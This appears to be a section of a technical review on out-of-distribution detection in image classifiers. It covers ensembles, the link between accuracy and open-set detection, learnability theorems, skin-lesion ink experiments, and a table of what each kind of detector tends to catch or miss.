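An ensemble measures how much several trained networks disagree. This disagreement is meant to capture uncertainty about which model is right, which should be greater on unfamiliar inputs. Li and colleagues object that this uncertainty shrinks as training data accumulate. With unlimited in-distribution data, only one model would remain plausible and the disagreement would vanish, even though inputs from new classes could still appear.

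One experiment used a linear classifier on the features of a ResNet-18, with aeroplanes, dogs and trucks as classes. The range of plausible classifiers was estimated mathematically instead of by training many of them. As the amount of in-distribution data grew, this range narrowed and out-of-distribution detection got worse, approaching the performance of a single classifier.

This experiment's result may not hold for large networks. A linear classifier on fixed features has relatively few parameters, so enough data will determine nearly all of them. Two large networks can agree on every cat and dog and still disagree on aeroplanes, because the training photographs don't determine their answers on other images. The batch test by Ginsberg and colleagues relies on networks being able to disagree in this way. But separately trained networks won't necessarily disagree. If they all learn to recognise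 dogs by their muzzles, they will all classify a wolf as a dog. Ensembles can improve detection, as in the CIFAR tests by Fort and colleagues, but adding members doesn't guarantee that any of them will detect the new class.

### Do better classifiers detect more?

*Open-Set Recognition*, by Vaze and colleagues, provides the strongest evidence against the pessimistic view. It reports that classifiers that fit their known classes very closely do better on unknown ones.

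In one study, researchers trained a small network on some of the classes in each of several standard datasets and tested it on the remaining classes or on classes from a related dataset. They compared maximum softmax probability (MSP) with two versions of a method that learns points representing what each class is not. Across datasets and methods, the correlation between accuracy on known classes and AUROC for unknown ones was 0.95. The datasets themselves could explain part of this correlation, since a dataset that is easy to classify, such as handwritten digits, may also make unknown classes easy to detect.

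Vaze and colleagues avoided that problem in their ImageNet tests by using the same images for every network. They chose two sets of 1,000 unknown classes, one similar in meaning to the known classes and one less similar. Across different kinds of network, the correlation was 0.88 on the similar set and 0.63 on the less similar set. Within the ResNet family, it was at least 0.99 on both.

This also suggested a simple way to improve detection. They trained the ordinary classifier for longer, with more varied alterations of the training images and other standard improvements, and used the maximum logit as the score. This beat the previous best results on four of six open-set benchmarks. With the same improvements, the leading specialised method did hardly any better than this baseline, so some of its earlier advantage had come from comparing it with a poorly trained classifier.

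Vaze and colleagues explain the correlation through calibration. A classifier is calibrated if, for example, about 80% of the answers to which it assigns 80% probability are right. More accurate classifiers should tend to be better calibrated, so they should also detect unknown classes better if low confidence also indicates an unknown class.

The second step doesn't follow from calibration, which concerns only inputs from known classes. In the example with muzzles and paws, the classifier is perfectly calibrated and as accurate as any classifier can be, yet it can't detect wolves at all. The correlation must therefore depend on how real networks become more accurate. Perhaps they learn richer features, which also separate many new classes.

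Later results partly support the correlation. Li and colleagues tested MSP on 54 networks and found that, among the weaker ones, AUROC rose almost linearly with ImageNet accuracy. On ImageNet-OOD, AUROC varied much more among networks with an accuracy of around 75% or higher. Some of the best had been trained on all of ImageNet-21K, which contains the ImageNet-OOD classes, and had much higher AUROC than other networks with similar accuracy. Vaze and colleagues note that their vision transformer had the same advantage. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier describe a study by Krumpl and colleagues, which found that average AUROC first rose with accuracy and then fell slightly for training recipes that use strong regularisation, such as blending pairs of images.

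These findings are compatible with the argument against classifiers, because detection can correlate with accuracy even if the best detectors are still poor. With the largest DINOv2 model, MSP still accepted 56% of ImageNet-OOD at the usual threshold, compared with 77% for a ResNet-50. The more accurate of two ordinary classifiers will probably detect new classes better but still miss many of them.

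### When detection is learnable

Experiments can't show whether a cleverer algorithm would solve the problem. Fang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, approach it mathematically. In their setting, OOD inputs have labels outside the label set, and the classifier $h$ has one extra answer, "OOD". If a share $\alpha$ of test inputs is OOD, its risk, or average loss from wrong answers, is

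$$R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\,R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\,R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

The theory fixes a set of models and a set of situations. Each situation consists of an ID distribution, an OOD distribution and a share $\alpha$. OOD detection is learnable if some algorithm, given only ID examples, gets as close as desired to the lowest possible risk in every situation as the number of examples grows. The same rate of convergence must hold for all the situations.

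Fang and colleagues prove that this requires, for every pair of distributions and every $\alpha$ below 1,

$$\inf_h R^{\alpha}(h) = (1-\alpha)\inf_h R^{\text{in}}(h) + \alpha\inf_h R^{\text{out}}(h)$$

where $\inf$ is the lowest risk that the models can reach or approach. In other words, doing well on ID inputs must not conflict with doing well on OOD inputs.

Overlap between the two distributions creates such a conflict. Suppose the ID source produces 0 or 1 with equal probability, and the OOD source produces 1 or 2 with equal probability. A detector that accepts everything makes no errors on ID inputs, and one that flags everything makes none on OOD inputs, so the right-hand side is 0. But when half the inputs are OOD, a value of 1 is equally likely to come from either source, so even the best detector is wrong on a quarter of all inputs.

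The training data can't show whether a detector should accept or flag the value 1, which can be ID or OOD. The detector should accept it if 10% of inputs are OOD and flag it if 90% are, but the ID examples look the same in both cases. Fang and colleagues prove that OOD detection is therefore not learnable when every pair of ID and OOD distributions is possible, for any set of models with more than one way of dividing inputs into ID and OOD.

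AUROC doesn't depend on the share of OOD inputs, but learning a detector that maximizes it has a similar limit. In the earlier example with training data from $N(0,1)$, the best score for OOD data from $N(2,1)$ has an AUROC of 0.921, and so does the best score for $N(-2,1)$. If the OOD data come equally from both, no score has an AUROC above 0.855. The matching condition for AUROC would require 0.921 for this mixture, so no algorithm can learn the best score for every such case from ID data alone.

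Even when the ID and OOD distributions don't overlap, a set of models may be too simple to separate them. Suppose a detector can only flag all numbers above some threshold, the ID source produces 1 or 3, and the OOD source always produces 2. No threshold accepts both 1 and 3 while flagging 2. More flexible models can handle this pattern but fail on a finer one. Fang and colleagues measure flexibility by the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the models can divide into two groups in every possible way. They prove that a finite VC dimension rules out learnability for non-overlapping distributions, provided that for every input some model flags it, and that there is no limit on how many inputs a model can accept. Ordinary neural networks generally have a finite VC dimension.

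OOD detection becomes learnable if there are finitely many possible inputs and the models are flexible enough. A detector can then flag every input it didn't see in training. If no input can be both ID and OOD, it catches all OOD inputs. With $m$ possible inputs and $n$ training examples, the expected share of ID inputs it wrongly flags is at most $m/(en)$, where $e \approx 2.718$. For ten possible inputs and 100 examples, this is 3.7%. But there are about $10^{7398}$ possible colour images of CIFAR size, so this bound is useless for photographs.

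A more practical result covers a finite number of ID distributions, such as the few datasets that researchers train on. For bounded inputs, detection is learnable if and only if, for each ID distribution, a single model can perform nearly as well as possible on the ID data and on every OOD distribution that might accompany it. Fang and colleagues conclude that detection can succeed when OOD images differ clearly from ID images in both content and style, but that nobody should expect one algorithm to work everywhere.

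This condition also covers the failure that Li and colleagues describe. A network's features for two classes can be hard to tell apart even when photographs of them are easy to tell apart. In the example with two measurements, wolves and dogs hardly overlap, so a detector that uses both measurements can do well. If every available model uses only muzzle length, they overlap completely. With as many wolves as known animals, the best rule then flags nearly everything with a dog-like muzzle and wrongly flags every dog, and dogs are a quarter of all inputs.

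The 2021 result by Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath about distributions with identical scores leads to a similar conclusion. A detector that can give different inputs the same score can't guarantee an AUROC above 0.5 without assumptions about which OOD distributions matter.

Both results concern guarantees, not how often detectors fail in practice, so a high score on one benchmark doesn't contradict them. But they do mean that the score is evidence about other OOD data only if there is reason to think those data are similar to the benchmark's.

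### Red ink and black ink

Recent medical tests show that this similarity may have to be very narrow. In *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection*, Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign using photographs without ink marks, then tested detectors on photographs with ink. The inked photographs are OOD by the distribution-gap definition but ID by class, since the lesions are still malignant or benign. Many also matter under the failure-based definition, because the classifier's accuracy was 9 points lower with black ink and 20 points lower with purple ink.

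The Mahalanobis score had a 31.5% higher AUROC for red ink, which resembles the reddish lesions, than for black ink. This contradicts the usual expectation that OOD inputs are harder to detect when they look more like the training data. Most of the 40 detectors did worse when the ink or another added object differed in colour from the lesions. On the real skin photographs, AUROC fell by an average of 7.1 points for feature-based detectors and 1.5 points for those based on the classifier's confidence. Detectors that did well on similar colours tended to lose more, so the smaller drop doesn't make the confidence scores better overall.

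Red and black marks may also have differed in shape or position, so Anthony and colleagues recoloured the colour charts that appear in some photographs, and the pattern remained. They also trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts in chest X-rays and added small squares to the test images. Hearts normally look bright in X-rays, and bright squares were easier to detect than dark ones. After they darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect. This is good evidence that the classifier's task affects what the detector can find.

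The researchers explain the result for the features by the covariance matrix that also gives the Mahalanobis score its strength. Because of this matrix, the score gives little weight to directions in which the training features vary widely, and differences in colour tended to lie in those directions. Removing five colour-sensitive directions, which the researchers had identified from photographs with colour charts, reduced the gap between similar and dissimilar ink. Knowledge of one kind of OOD data therefore helped with another, whereas Li and colleagues had found that useful directions transferred badly from ImageNet-OOD to textures and plants. The transfer probably worked better here because charts and ink on skin photographs are much more alike.

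The 40 methods included outlier exposure and an extra class, with CIFAR-10 photographs as the outliers. These were two of the five methods that change the classifier's training, and the five lost 6.5 points on average when colours differed. Only one of the 40, a diffusion model that compares each image with its reconstruction, showed no drop on any of the three tests with skin photographs. It doesn't use the classifier, but neither do several methods that had large drops, so separating the detector from the classifier isn't enough to prevent a drop.

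Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict which detectors suit a particular network from the geometry of its training features, such as how tightly each class clusters around its mean. They fitted the predictor on VGG-13 networks and applied it to ResNet-18 networks without using OOD data from the ResNet-18 networks. For each network, the predictor narrowed 22 detectors to about eight. The best of these performed closer to the best of all 22 than any single fixed detector did, reducing the average gap by 55% to 80%.

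A shortlist of eight detectors has an advantage over a single detector. Compared with random shortlists of the same length, the reduction was about 36% for near-OOD and mid-distance data and 65% for far-OOD data. But on 47 ImageNet models and on fine-tuned transformers, the predictor did about as well as a random shortlist. The predictor may therefore help someone choose between detectors for closely related networks, but they still need to test the shortlist on the OOD data they expect.

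### What to expect from each kind of detector

The table covers detectors that have seen no OOD examples. Uncertainty detectors, such as MSP, use the classifier's output. Feature-distance detectors include the Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour scores, and density detectors flag inputs that a generative model assigns low density. The entries are tendencies, and a particular network or dataset can reverse them.

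| Definition | Detector | Tends to catch | Tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class-based | Uncertainty | New classes that leave the classifier undecided between known ones | New classes that it confidently takes for a known one, such as dogs labelled as trucks |
| Class-based | Feature distance | New classes with features far from every known class | New classes whose features overlap a known class, such as dogs when cats are the only known animals |
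| Class-based | Density | New classes with unusual, highly varied pixel patterns | New classes in simple images, such as house numbers for a model trained on CIFAR-10 |
| Distribution-gap | Uncertainty | Changes of style that make the classifier hesitate | Changes that leave it confident, such as business reviews in place of film reviews |
| Distribution-gap | Feature distance | Changes in directions where the training features vary little | Changes in directions where they vary widely, such as black ink on skin photographs |
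| Distribution-gap | Density | Random noise, and text in an unfamiliar style | Greyer images and repetitive text, which can seem more typical than the training data |
| Failure-based | Uncertainty | Errors on ambiguous or difficult inputs | Confident errors, whether the class is known or new |
| Failure-based | Feature distance | Errors on inputs with unusual features | Errors on ordinary-looking inputs of known classes |
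| Failure-based | Density | Errors that happen to fall on low-density inputs | Errors on typical inputs, because the score doesn't use the classifier's answer |
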